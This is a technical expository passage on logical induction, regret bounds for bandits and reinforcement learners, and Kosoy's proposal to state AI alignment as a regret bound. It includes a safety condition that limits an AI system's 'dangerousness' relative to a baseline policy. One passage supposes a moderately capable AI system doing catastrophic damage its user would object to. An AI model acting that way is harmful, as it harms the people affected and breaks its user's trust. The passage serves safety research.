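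A trader exploits the market if its net worth, measured across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 30. The trader never risks more than $14.50, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead in every plausible world. Its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the market, and a logical inductor therefore can't keep this price forever.

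A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. A trader that buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is on the list, the trader's shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion is pointwise, with traders in place of hypotheses. Each trader whose losses are limited also has a limit on its gains. The definition doesn't specify that limit, and there may be no single limit that holds for all such traders.

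### Provability induction

The main attraction of logical induction is that its prices can become accurate before the deductive process proves or disproves the sentences being priced. Probabilities that changed only after a proof was found would be of little use.

Let $\phi_n$ be the statement that at least one of the 1,000 digits of π after position $10^n$ is a 7. Suppose $\phi_n is true for every $n$. This seems very likely, since 1,000 random digits have only about a $2 \times 10^{-46}$ chance of containing no 7. A program can write $\phi_n$ down quickly, because the position is a 1 followed by $n$ zeros. Computing the digits would prove $\phi_n$, but the time this takes with known methods grows exponentially with $n$. There may be no single proof that covers every $n$.

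The provability induction theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues applies to any sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. It states that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

On day $n$, the logical inductor prices the $n$-th sentence, which the deductive process may not prove until much later. The inductor therefore learns the pattern in the digits of π long before anyone could check each case.

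The proof is by contradiction. If $P_n(\phi_n)$ doesn't approach 1, it is below some fixed level, say 90 cents, on infinitely many days. A trader waits for such a day $a$, buys one share of $\phi_a$, and holds it until the deductive process has proved $\phi_a$, which makes the share worth one dollar in every plausible world. Then it starts again. It never has more than 90 cents of its original money at risk, and each round earns more than 10 cents. There are infinitely many rounds, so the trader exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor.

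In the full proof, this trader reduces its orders gradually near 90 cents to satisfy continuity. It must also run in polynomial time, so it can spend only limited time each day checking for a proof. This limit may delay its next purchase but doesn't reduce its profit.

If the digits far out in π look random to every reasoner with the inductor's own running time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The digits must be far out because a program can compute the $n$-th digit in time polynomial in $n$. If the market priced the $n$-th digit on day $n$, a trader could bet on the right answer each day, and the price of that answer would approach one dollar.

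### No program can compute the date

Provability induction is an eventual guarantee. For each sequence and each tolerance, such as 10 cents, there is a day after which the price stays within the tolerance. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the speed of convergence only briefly, and their main result on it is negative.

A simple version of the argument starts with a hypothetical program that takes any sentence and outputs a day after which the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. The price of every provable sentence approaches one dollar and the price of every refutable sentence approaches zero, so we could run the market until each sentence's day and check whether its price is above 50 cents. This would separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do for Peano arithmetic.

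The paper proves a stronger result about a date that only has to be right for provable sentences. Suppose a program computes a number $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ such that, if $\phi$ is provable, its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ after day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. To find out whether $\phi$ is provable, we run two searches at once, one for a proof of $\phi$ and one for a day after $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ on which the price is at or below $1-\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ of the form $1/b$.

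If $\phi$ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If $\phi$ isn't provable, its price settles below one dollar (by another theorem in the paper), so the second search succeeds. Either way, we learn in finite time whether $\phi$ is provable. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so $f$ can't be computable.

This also means that no program can turn every efficient sequence of theorems into a date for provability induction. Such a program would compute $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ when given the sequence that repeats $\phi$ every day. People may still be able to prove a date for a particular sequence, just as they can prove that particular programs halt.

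The result applies to every logical inductor, however much computing time it uses. Within this limit, Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days needed for prices to settle, but they leave this as an open problem. For example, admitting only traders that run in quadratic time would make the prices faster to compute but less accurate. Even the running time of their own algorithm has no definite value, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices.

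### A limit on each trader's gain

The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one large trader, called the trading firm, and sets prices that the firm can't beat.

1. A program lists the traders as number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The firm ignores trader $k$ before day $k$, so it only has to deal with finitely many traders each day.
2. For each trader $k$ and each whole number $b$, the firm runs a copy with a loss limit of $b$ dollars. It scales down the copy's orders if they could take its net worth below $-b$ in a plausible world.
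3. The firm adds up the orders of all copies, after multiplying those of each copy by $2^{-k-b}$.
4. The algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's orders for day $n$ gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Such prices exist because the firm's orders change continuously with prices. Suppose there is only one sentence to price. If the firm buys at one dollar, that price is safe, since no share is ever worth more. If it sells at zero, that price is safe too. Otherwise it sells at one dollar and buys at zero, so at some price in between it does neither. With several sentences, a fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

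The firm's total gain is at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ dollar. If any trader exploited the market, its copy with a large enough loss limit would gain without limit, and so would the firm, because the other copies can lose only a limited amount. That contradicts the bound, so no trader exploits the market.

The same calculation gives a number for each trader. Suppose trader $k$ starts on day $k$ or later and never risks as much as $b$ dollars. The firm then doesn't scale down its orders, and its gain $G$ adds $2^{-k-b}G$ to the firm's total. The combined loss of all other copies is at most

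$$\sum_{k'}\sum_{b'} 2^{-k'-b'}\,b' = 1 \cdot 2 = 2$$

dollars. The firm's total is at most 1, so $2^{-k-b}G - 2 \le 1$, which gives

$$G \le 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

For $k = 100$ and $b = 1$, the limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. The trader in the proof of provability induction earns more than 10 cents on each purchase, so the limit allows it at most about $7.6 \times 10^{31}$ purchases. Making that many at one per second would take more than 100 trillion times the age of the universe.

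The limit is much smaller if trader $k$ has the weight $1/(k(k+1))$ instead of $2^{-k}$. These weights also sum to 1, so the same steps give a limit of $3k(k+1)2^b$, or $60,600 for $k = 100$ and $b = 1$. The limit is also much smaller for a trader that reinvests its winnings. If it starts with 50 cents and always spends all its money at a price below 90 cents, each success multiplies its money by more than 10/9, so the number of purchases grows only with the logarithm of the limit on gains.

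The table gives the largest possible number of purchases below 90 cents, for traders that start on day $k$ or later and risk less than one dollar. It assumes a sharp threshold at 90 cents. Gradual orders would make the numbers larger.

| Position $k$ | One share, weight $2^{-k}$ | Reinvesting, weight $2^{-k}$ | One share, weight $1/(k(k+1))$ | Reinvesting, weight $1/(k(k+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
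| 10 | about 61,000 | 89 | about 6,600 | 68 |
| 100 | about $7.6 \times 10^{31}$ | 681 | about 606,000 | 111 |
| 1,000 | about $6.4 \times 10^{302}$ | 6,602 | about 60 million | 154 |

Like Solomonoff's bound, the reinvesting trader's limit depends on the logarithm of a weight. The two traders are different programs, though, and would have different positions on the list.

### Purchases are not days

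The numbers in the table limit how often the trader can buy at a low price, not how often the price is low. The trader spends its money on one sentence and then has to wait for the proof. Until the proof arrives, the price can be too low every day without the market losing any more money.

Suppose the deductive process proves $\phi_n$ on day $2^n$. If the trader buys a share on day 10, the share pays on day 1,024. The price can be low on all 1,013 days in between, and the trader can't respond. If it buys again on day 1,024, its next chance comes on day $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. A limit of 68 purchases therefore barely constrains such a market in any realistic period.

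The trader could buy less each time, but its total risk must stay limited, so most purchases during a long wait would have to be tiny. The market would then lose very little money on most of its mistakes, and those mistakes would use up very little of the limit on the trader's gain. But if every proof arrived within ten days, the trader could buy a share on every bad day and never risk as much as ten dollars, so the limit on its gain would also limit the number of bad days. In Solomonoff induction, the answer arrives immediately after each prediction, so the bound applies to the errors themselves.

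Changes in the price of a single sentence have a better bound, because a trader can sell a share without waiting for a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to show that every price converges. If a price moved from below 40 cents to above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limit on gains also bounds the number of swings. To keep its orders continuous, the trader can start buying at 45 cents and finish by 40, and start selling at 55 cents and finish by 60. Each full swing then multiplies its money by at least $55/45$. If it starts with 50 cents and has position 100, its limit of $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars allows at most 357 swings under the original weights.

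We can compute such a number for any sentence from the position of its trader, but no program can compute in general when the last swing will happen. Likewise, in the example of the switch on day $k$, the limit on the number of mistakes did not determine when they would happen.

### Is the criterion too weak?

Researchers have disagreed about how useful the logical induction criterion is without convergence rates. Critics object that it only prevents a trader from winning an unlimited amount, without limiting how long the market takes to correct the mispricing that the trader exploits. If each desirable property of the prices corresponds to one trader, each property eventually holds, but there may be no day on which they all hold, even approximately. This is because on day $n$ the algorithm has not yet considered any trader after number $n$.

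They compare the criterion with a bad method for solving an equation, which is to try every fraction in an arbitrary order and keep the best one so far. Given enough time, both this method and a good numerical method get as close to a solution as we like, but only the good one is useful. A definition that both methods satisfy is little help in choosing between them.

One reply is that no learner could have a uniform date, for the same reason as in the switch example. Bayesian inference and structural risk minimization have this limitation too, and people still find them valuable.

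No common date can work for all traders. Suppose that after some day no trader could increase its money by more than 1 percent. For any later day, a program can compute that day's market prices for the statements "this program will print 1" through "this program will print 1,048,576" and print the number whose statement has the lowest price. Exactly one of these statements is true, so on late days their prices add up to about one dollar, and the lowest is at most about a millionth of a dollar. A trader with the right number written into its program can buy a share of the true statement at that price and multiply its money by about a million.

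This trader contains a fact that the market would have taken too long to work out. It doesn't reveal a pattern that the market should have noticed. Every computable market lacks some such facts on every day, so no computable market could meet a requirement that no trader can profit after a fixed date. The defenders therefore suggest a limit on each trader's gain, as in the mistake-bound model, and the algorithm already has such a limit.

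The example also shows that such a limit can't be much smaller for complicated traders, because it must grow somewhat exponentially with program length. Specifying one of 1,048,576 numbers takes 20 bits, and those bits allow the trader to multiply its money by about $2^{20}$. If a program of $L$ bits has weight $2^{-L}$, then 20 more bits also raise the limit on the trader's gain by a factor of $2^{20}$.

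Critics answer that the impossibility of a uniform version counts against the framework. Garrabrant and colleagues chose to use polynomial-time traders and chose how to define exploitation, and they could have chosen differently. If these choices lead to a weak guarantee and rule out the obvious stronger one, perhaps they are the wrong way to describe good reasoning under limited time. A version of the algorithm with a sensible order of traders may still work well, but the criterion wouldn't explain why. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some enormous number of days, no one now alive would see different prices, but the algorithm would no longer satisfy the criterion.

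Defenders point out that it would keep the guarantee for the traders already on the list. Provability induction needs only one trader for each sequence and tolerance, so these results would still hold for every sequence whose traders are early enough on the list. As with structural risk minimization, the user can put the traders that seem most useful first.

The critics are right about the criterion. One of the paper's theorems implies that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. A market could price every sentence at zero for a billion days, then switch to the prices of the original algorithm, and still be a logical inductor. So if we know only that a system is a logical inductor, we can't infer anything about its prices on any given day.

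The defenders are right about the algorithm. It has a bound on each trader's gain that the criterion does not require. In its first billion days, the all-zero market could lose far more than that bound allows to a trader early in the algorithm's order. Anyone who wants to rely on logical induction should therefore ask for the order of the traders and the limit on each one's gain, as well as a proof that the criterion holds.

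The same construction works for predicting observations instead of theorems. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) replaces traders with gamblers that bet on what a forecaster will see next, and also combines a countable set of them by giving each a weight. A similar calculation shows that each gambler can win at most an amount inversely proportional to its weight. The defenders also expected a limit on the total distance between a forecaster's predictions and the range that a correct partial model allows. Kusum has since proved such a limit for the reflective predictor of the previous section, but it applies to observations that arrive one after another, so it doesn't cover sentences whose proofs may arrive arbitrarily late.

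### The final prices fail the test

The price of each sentence converges to a final value. These final prices are in many ways ideal, because they give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and they obey the laws of probability for all other sentences. Yet *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market that used the final prices from the first day would be exploitable.

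The argument uses sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, arranged like the possible outcomes of a series of coin tosses. Level $m$ contains $2^m$ sentences, exactly one of which is true. Their prices must add up to one dollar, or a trader could profit from the difference. At least one sentence on level 20 therefore costs less than a millionth of a dollar.

The trader goes through the sentences one by one. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends one dollar on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it gets its dollar back every time and never risks more than that. When it reaches the cheap sentence on level 20, its dollar buys more than a million shares. In any plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader's net worth is about a million dollars for that day. It gets richer still on later levels, so its net worth has no upper limit.

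The trader never collects this money. It sells the shares for one dollar the next day, and even in the worlds that make it richest, it is down a dollar most of the time. It exploits the market only because the definition counts its net worth in the best plausible world on each day. One could instead require the trader's net worth to eventually stay above any given amount. But a commenter on the result sketches a trader that would probably exploit constant prices even under that definition. At each step $n$, it spends $2^{-n}$ dollars on the claim that the first $n$ sentences in a sequence are all true, choosing the sequence so that this claim costs at most $2^{-n}$ dollars. It spends at most one dollar in total, and if all the sentences are true, it gains at least one share worth a dollar at every step.

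Another proposal is to count only gains in a set of worlds that has positive probability. Constant prices might then pass. But some researchers doubt that the change would make much practical difference, because a useful method has to work for every deductive process. According to an unpublished result, a weaker criterion allows constant prices, but any single method that satisfies it for every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion. Constant prices can't satisfy the weaker criterion for every deductive process, because no fixed price is right both for a process that proves a sentence and for one that refutes it.

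So a market that is useless for a billion days can satisfy the original criterion, while one that is right about every theorem from the start can fail it. This seems less troubling if we treat the criterion as a test of how a method learns. A market that starts with the final prices has nothing left to learn about theorems, and no program can compute those prices anyway. But these examples show that being hard to exploit is different from being accurate, and that a proof of the first is only indirect evidence of the second.

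### Predicting another program

In *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, Levine (2026) suggests a use for logical induction in dealings between AI agents. Two programs that can read each other's code may each want to cooperate only if the other will. Each can search for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperate if it finds one. If both search for proofs of up to $k$ characters, they cooperate once $k$ is large enough, but how large $k$ must be for a particular proof system is an open problem. A program that has to act before it finds a proof could instead use a logical inductor's price for the sentence "the other program cooperates".

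The guarantee is of limited help with a single decision. Suppose an agent meets a different program each day, can quickly write down the sentence saying that the day's program cooperates, and all the programs do cooperate. By provability induction, the prices of these sentences approach one dollar, but the agent doesn't know whether the price is already close to one dollar on the day it has to decide. If it can check soon after each meeting what the program did, the limit on traders' gains also limits how many times the price can be badly wrong. If checking takes much longer for each new program, the same limit still allows a very long series of bad prices.

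## What do regret bounds promise about an agent that acts?

A regret bound limits how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy in a stated set, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A predictor usually learns the right answer after each prediction, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. To find out whether another action is better, the agent has to try it and risk losing reward.

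Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the agent faces the same choice in every round. If $v^*_\mu$ is the expected reward per round of the best policy in environment $\mu$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(T) = T\,v^*_\mu - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

A regret of 1,000 after a million rounds means that the agent fell short of the best policy by 0.001 per round on average.

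### Worst-case, per-environment and Bayesian bounds

Researchers prove regret bounds of three kinds, which differ in how they treat the unknown environment.

| Kind | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(T) \le R(T)$ for every $\mu$ | uniform |
| Per-environment | $\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(T) \le R_\mu(T)$ for every $\mu$ | pointwise, a per-hypothesis bound |
| Bayesian | $\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(T) \le R(T)$ | one number, but only for the average under the prior $w$ |

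A worst-case regret bound that grows more slowly than $T$ gives a uniform time bound on average regret. If $R(T) = \sqrt{2T}$, for example, average regret is at most 1 percent after 20,000 rounds in every environment. Total regret can keep growing, so the worst-case bound does not give a uniform count bound.

A Bayesian bound also gives a number in advance, but regret in a single environment can be much worse than the average. Since expected regret is never negative, an environment with weight $w$ can have regret of at most $R(T)/w$. Suppose the Bayesian bound is 500 after a million rounds and the true environment has weight 1/1,000. Then its regret could be 500,000, or half the maximum total reward. The bound for Solomonoff induction grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, so the same weight limits the predictor's expected total relative entropy to $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9.

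### A bandit with two arms

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent pulls one of $K$ arms in each round and receives a random reward (in this section, $K$ is the number of arms, not a complexity). Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. Suppose there are two arms whose averages differ by a gap $\Delta$, and the agent plays $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds.

A simple agent pulls each arm $m$ times and then sticks with the one that did better. By Hoeffding's inequality, it picks the worse arm with probability at most $e^{-m\Delta^2}$, which is at most $1/T$ when $m = \ln T/\Delta^2$. Each of the $m$ pulls of the worse arm adds $\Delta$ to the expected regret, for a total of $\ln T/\Delta$, and the chance of a wrong choice adds at most another $\Delta$. For a gap of 0.1 and $T = 10^6$, the agent pulls each arm 1,382 times and its expected regret is at most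 about 138.

This agent needs to know the gap, but not which arm is better. An agent that doesn't know the gap can achieve a bound of the same order with a larger constant, for instance by always pulling the arm with the highest plausible average.

The bound $\ln T/\Delta$ becomes useless as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks, because nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart. But when the gap is small, each mistake adds little regret. Total regret can never exceed $\Delta T$, the regret from pulling the worse arm every time, so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

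| Gap $\Delta$ | $\ln T/\Delta$ | $\Delta T$ | Smaller limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 500,000 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 138 | 100,000 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 1,382 | 10,000 | 1,382 |
| 0.0037 | about 3,700 | about 3,700 | about 3,700 |
| 0.001 | 13,816 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 138,155 | 100 | 100 |

The two limits meet at $\Delta = \sqrt{\ln T/T}$, about 0.0037, where both equal $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. So the per-environment bound and an obvious cap together give a uniform bound of about 3,700. Algorithms designed for the worst case achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, without the logarithm, which is 1,414 here if we ignore the constant.

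No agent can achieve worst-case regret much better than order $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the average rewards of two arms differ by 0.001, each reward is 0 or 1, and both averages are close to 1/2. After 500,000 pulls of each arm, the expected difference between the two totals is 500, which is about one standard deviation. So even after these million pulls, the agent can easily favor the worse arm, and it has lost a good part of the 1,000 in expected reward that it would have lost by always pulling that arm.

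The uniform bound grows much faster with $T$ than the per-environment bound. After 100 million rounds, the bound for a gap of 0.1 has risen only from 138 to 184, while $\sqrt{KT}$ has risen to 14,142. The worst gap shrinks as $T$ grows, so no single environment follows the worst-case curve for every $T$. A user who doesn't know the gap can plan only with the uniform bound. But the rewards gradually reveal the gap, so the user can eventually learn roughly which per-environment bound applies. With the switch on day $k$, by contrast, nothing before day $k$ gives any information about $k$.

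Neither bound guarantees a time after which the agent always pulls the better arm. An agent that doesn't know the gap can never stop trying the arm that looks worse, because there is always some chance that this arm is better and had an unlucky start. It does try that arm less and less often.

### Markov decision processes

In most applications, an action also changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a regret bound by Auer and colleagues for this setting. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret after $t$ steps is at most of order $dS\sqrt{At}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The diameter $d$ is the average number of steps a good policy needs to get from one state to another, for the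 worst pair of states. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, the expression is about 71,000 after a million steps, or 7 percent of the largest possible total reward.

This bound is uniform over all processes with the same $S$, $A$ and $d$. The bound is infinite if the agent can enter a state that it can never get back from, a case covered in the next section.

A counterpart to the mistake bound limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Lattimore and Hutter proved such a bound that holds with high probability for every process with a given number of possible transitions. The bound is uniform, but as with other count bounds, the bad steps can come at any time.

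### Asymptotic optimality

A realistic world has far too many states for such bounds. Theorists of general reinforcement learning therefore let the next observation depend on the whole history, and assume only that the environment belongs to some countable class, such as all computable environments. The value $V^\pi_\mu$ of policy $\pi$ after a given history is its expected future reward in environment $\mu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best possible value after the same history is $V^*_\mu$. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu$ goes to zero for every $\mu$ in the class.

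Lattimore and Hutter distinguished a strong version, in which the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1, from a weak one, in which only its average over time does. The difference matters because the agent has to keep exploring. Suppose staying at home gives a modest reward every day, while going to check a door takes several days and the door is usually locked. In environment $k$ the door opens on day $k$, and in one further environment it never opens. A predictor would see the change on day $k$ and make one mistake, but an agent that stays at home sees the same rewards as before and can miss the better ones forever.

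So the agent has to keep making trips forever, and each trip is a loss if the door is still locked. If it goes on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the gap on those days does not shrink, but the average gap over time does, provided the trips stay short. This agent meets the weak condition in the example but fails the strong one. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong condition for all computable environments. Deterministic policies cannot meet even the weak condition for all of them if the agent's horizon, the stretch of future it cares about, grows in proportion to its age, because exploration then takes up a fixed share of all time.

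Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent, which maximizes its average reward under a prior, doesn't explore enough. In the version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, staying home is worth 1/2. Trips get longer as the agent ages, so a trip to a locked door on day $t$ is worth at most $1/t$. Suppose the door never opens and the agent keeps trying it anyway.

1. By dominance, the agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, so it comes to expect almost nothing from a trip.
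2. The environment with the locked door fits all the evidence and keeps at least its original weight $w$. The agent therefore expects at least $w/2$ from staying at home.
3. At some point $w/2$ is more than it expects from a trip, and it stays at home for good.

Another environment is the same until the agent gives up, and then opens the door. The agent never notices, and its value stays 1/2 below the best possible forever. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent's average reward under the prior is still the highest possible, so low Bayesian regret can coexist with a permanent loss in one environment. Dominance makes the agent's predictions accurate about what it sees, but not about what it would have seen if it had acted differently.

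Thompson sampling avoids this problem by adding randomness. The agent draws an environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It therefore still occasionally acts on environments it considers unlikely. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected gap goes to zero in any countable class of environments. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, the agent's regret is sublinear, meaning that regret per round goes to zero.

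These are eventual guarantees, with almost no content at a finite time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explicitly leaves out convergence rates, because the kind that PAC learning requires is impossible in general environments. In the example with the door, no single date works for every $k$. Sublinear regret is also a weak condition. A regret of $T/\ln\ln T$ is sublinear, but after a million rounds it is about 381,000, or 38 percent of the largest possible reward. Asymptotic optimality, like the logical induction criterion, does not constrain the first billion days, and it compares the agent only with the best it can still do after that.

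### Alignment as a regret bound

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, wants to state alignment as a regret bound. She first looks for a mathematical condition that would make an AI system safe, and then for algorithms that provably meet it. The condition is usually a limit on regret, with the reward defined by what the user wants. As a crude example, if the reward measured only how few people the system harms, a small enough regret would mean that it harms only a few more people than the best policy would. She starts from strong simplifying assumptions, such as a user who always knows what to do, and relaxes them one at a time.

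Kosoy favors Bayesian regret because a worst-case bound over all computable environments is impossible and a purely asymptotic result gives the user no numerical bound, whereas averaging under a prior does. She argues that any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. She thinks this holds for deep learning too, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. The objection that neural networks don't carry out Bayesian calculations doesn't affect her claim, because the Bayesian agent is only a benchmark for other algorithms.

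The value of a Bayesian regret bound depends heavily on which priors count as "natural". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that for every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, some prior makes that policy nearly the best. Such a prior can put almost all its weight on worlds where any departure from the policy ends all reward. Requiring low Bayesian regret under some prior therefore rules out no computable policy. There is no accepted account of which priors are natural, just as there is none for the choice of machine in Solomonoff induction. A bad choice does more harm for an agent that acts, because the agent may never try the actions that would correct it.

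### What realizability costs

A Bayesian regret bound assumes that the true environment has positive weight in the agent's prior. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) explains that this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and calculating its predictions would take far more computing power than the agent has.

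One common remedy is to add a term $cT$ to the regret bound, where $c$ measures how far the truth is from the nearest hypothesis and $T$ is the number of rounds. With $c = 0.01$, this term reaches 10,000 after a million rounds, and unlike the rest of the regret, its average per round never shrinks. These results also tend to require that the nearest hypothesis be accurate in every state, but real approximations are often inaccurate outside a certain region. Another remedy lets the environment change arbitrarily between episodes, but an agent with many states may need an infeasible number of episodes.

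Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, redefines a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions. Nature may pick any member of the set in each round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. Such a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, like the rule in Solomonoff induction that fixes only every second bit. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, fixed probabilities describe fairly well a household robot's movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can only narrow down the possibilities for the people around it.

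The agent judges each action by the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. Suppose a hypothesis implies that, whatever people do, the route through the hall succeeds at least 70 percent of the time and the route through the kitchen at least 40 percent. The best guaranteed value, called the maximin value, is 0.7, and regret is now the shortfall from 0.7 per round. If several hypotheses in the class are true at once, an agent with low regret against all of them earns at least roughly what the most favorable one guarantees.

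This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, but it lowers the benchmark. If the kitchen route would have succeeded 95 percent of the time, but no true hypothesis in the class implies this, the lost reward doesn't count as regret. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The bound's usefulness depends on whether the class contains a true hypothesis that is also informative.

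Appel and Kosoy do not compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, although this comparison is common in adversarial settings. They avoid it because earlier work had shown that, for some worlds of this type, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### How the robust bounds work

Kosoy has a deterministic toy model in which the proof takes only a few lines. Each hypothesis is a vector $h$ in a space of dimension $n$, and an outcome of an action is compatible with $h$ if $h$ satisfies a linear equation that depends on the action and the outcome. In each round, the agent picks the surviving hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value and takes the action that is best under it. If the outcome is compatible with that hypothesis, the reward is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees, so the agent incurs no regret. If it isn't, all surviving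 hypotheses must satisfy an equation that the chosen vector violates, so they lie in a space of lower dimension. This can happen at most $n$ times. With 20 dimensions, the regret is at most 20 however long the agent runs, which is a uniform count bound for an agent that acts. Kosoy concludes that hypotheses in the form of inequalities are much harder to learn, since violating one need not lower the dimension.

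Appel and Kosoy handle random outcomes with a more general method. An estimator forecasts the outcome of every action. The agent then randomizes over actions so that its regret is low under every hypothesis that nearly agrees with the forecast. If the true hypothesis is among these, the agent does well. Otherwise, the outcomes tend to reveal the forecast's error, and the total error is bounded.

That limit comes from a betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy credit partly to the work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits whenever the hypothesis is true and the forecast contradicts it. The estimator sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can end up with more than all the money, so for a class of $N$ hypotheses the total error $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $2^{100}$ hypotheses and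 $\delta = 0.001$, that is about 77, with no dependence on the number of rounds. One more bettor profits if the forecasts of reward are too optimistic, and this keeps the total excess $\alpha$ to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. For every hypothesis in the class and every environment compatible with it, the result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

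The decision-estimation coefficient $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)$ measures how much regret per round the agent may have to accept from hypotheses within about $\varepsilon$ of its forecast. If $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$, the bound after a million rounds is about 17,500 + 5,400 + 2,000, or roughly 25,000, which is 2.5 percent of the largest possible reward.

If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no agent can achieve worst-case regret of order $T^q$ for any $q$ below 1. If it shrinks like some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimation error is sublinear, the method above succeeds. There is still a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. For a coefficient of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$, which are about 32,000 and 1,000 after a million rounds.

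The paper improves the known bounds in two settings. In robust linear bandits, hypotheses are again solutions of linear equations. $Z$ is the dimension of their space, and $W$ is the number of equations. The factor $C$ depends on the geometry of the problem and can be large. The other setting has $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and nature chooses from a set of distributions at every step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

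| Setting | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | $Z^2\,C\sqrt{WT}$ | $Z\,C\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Robust Markov decision processes | $H^2 (SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ |

One factor of $H$ in the earlier bound for decision processes comes from a different scale for the rewards. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller only once $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions. With 10 steps per episode, the new bound guarantees an average regret of 1 percent only after about five billion episodes. The bound is uniform and explicit, but a world of 10 states is tiny, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can also achieve a rate of $\sqrt{T}$.

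### When the user is too complex to model

Kosoy has raised a serious objection to one of her own proposals, which measures an AI system's regret by the user's own beliefs and preferences at each moment. The proposal's bound assumes that the system's prior includes an accurate model of those beliefs, and it guarantees nothing if they are too complex for that. Incomplete hypotheses might still capture some features of those beliefs, but these may not be enough. Kosoy worries that a system of middling ability could be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage that the user would object to, but not powerful enough to model the user.

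She therefore proposed a further condition that must hold even if the system can't model the user. It compares two histories, using a fairly safe baseline policy, such as leaving decisions to people, and a future event $S$. In one history the baseline runs until $S$ happens, and in the other the learning system does. After $S$, both follow the policy that is best by the user's standards. The system's dangerousness with respect to $S$ is the expected utility of the baseline history minus that of the other. The condition limits dangerousness for every $S$, so that running the system makes things at most slightly worse than not running it. The comparison continues after $S$ because a system could do no immediate harm and still destroy opportunities that a better system could have used later.

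Kosoy gives a reason to think this is achievable without realizability. The system can test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions, just as a finished model is tested on a fresh test set, and act only on predictions that pass. If none pass, it follows the baseline and is safe but useless. She also notes that the system may become sure of how the user would answer a question without becoming sure that no later counterargument would change the answer. If safety depends on the user hearing both sides of an argument, no amount of testing can rule out such a counterargument in the worst case.

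### Unspent regret

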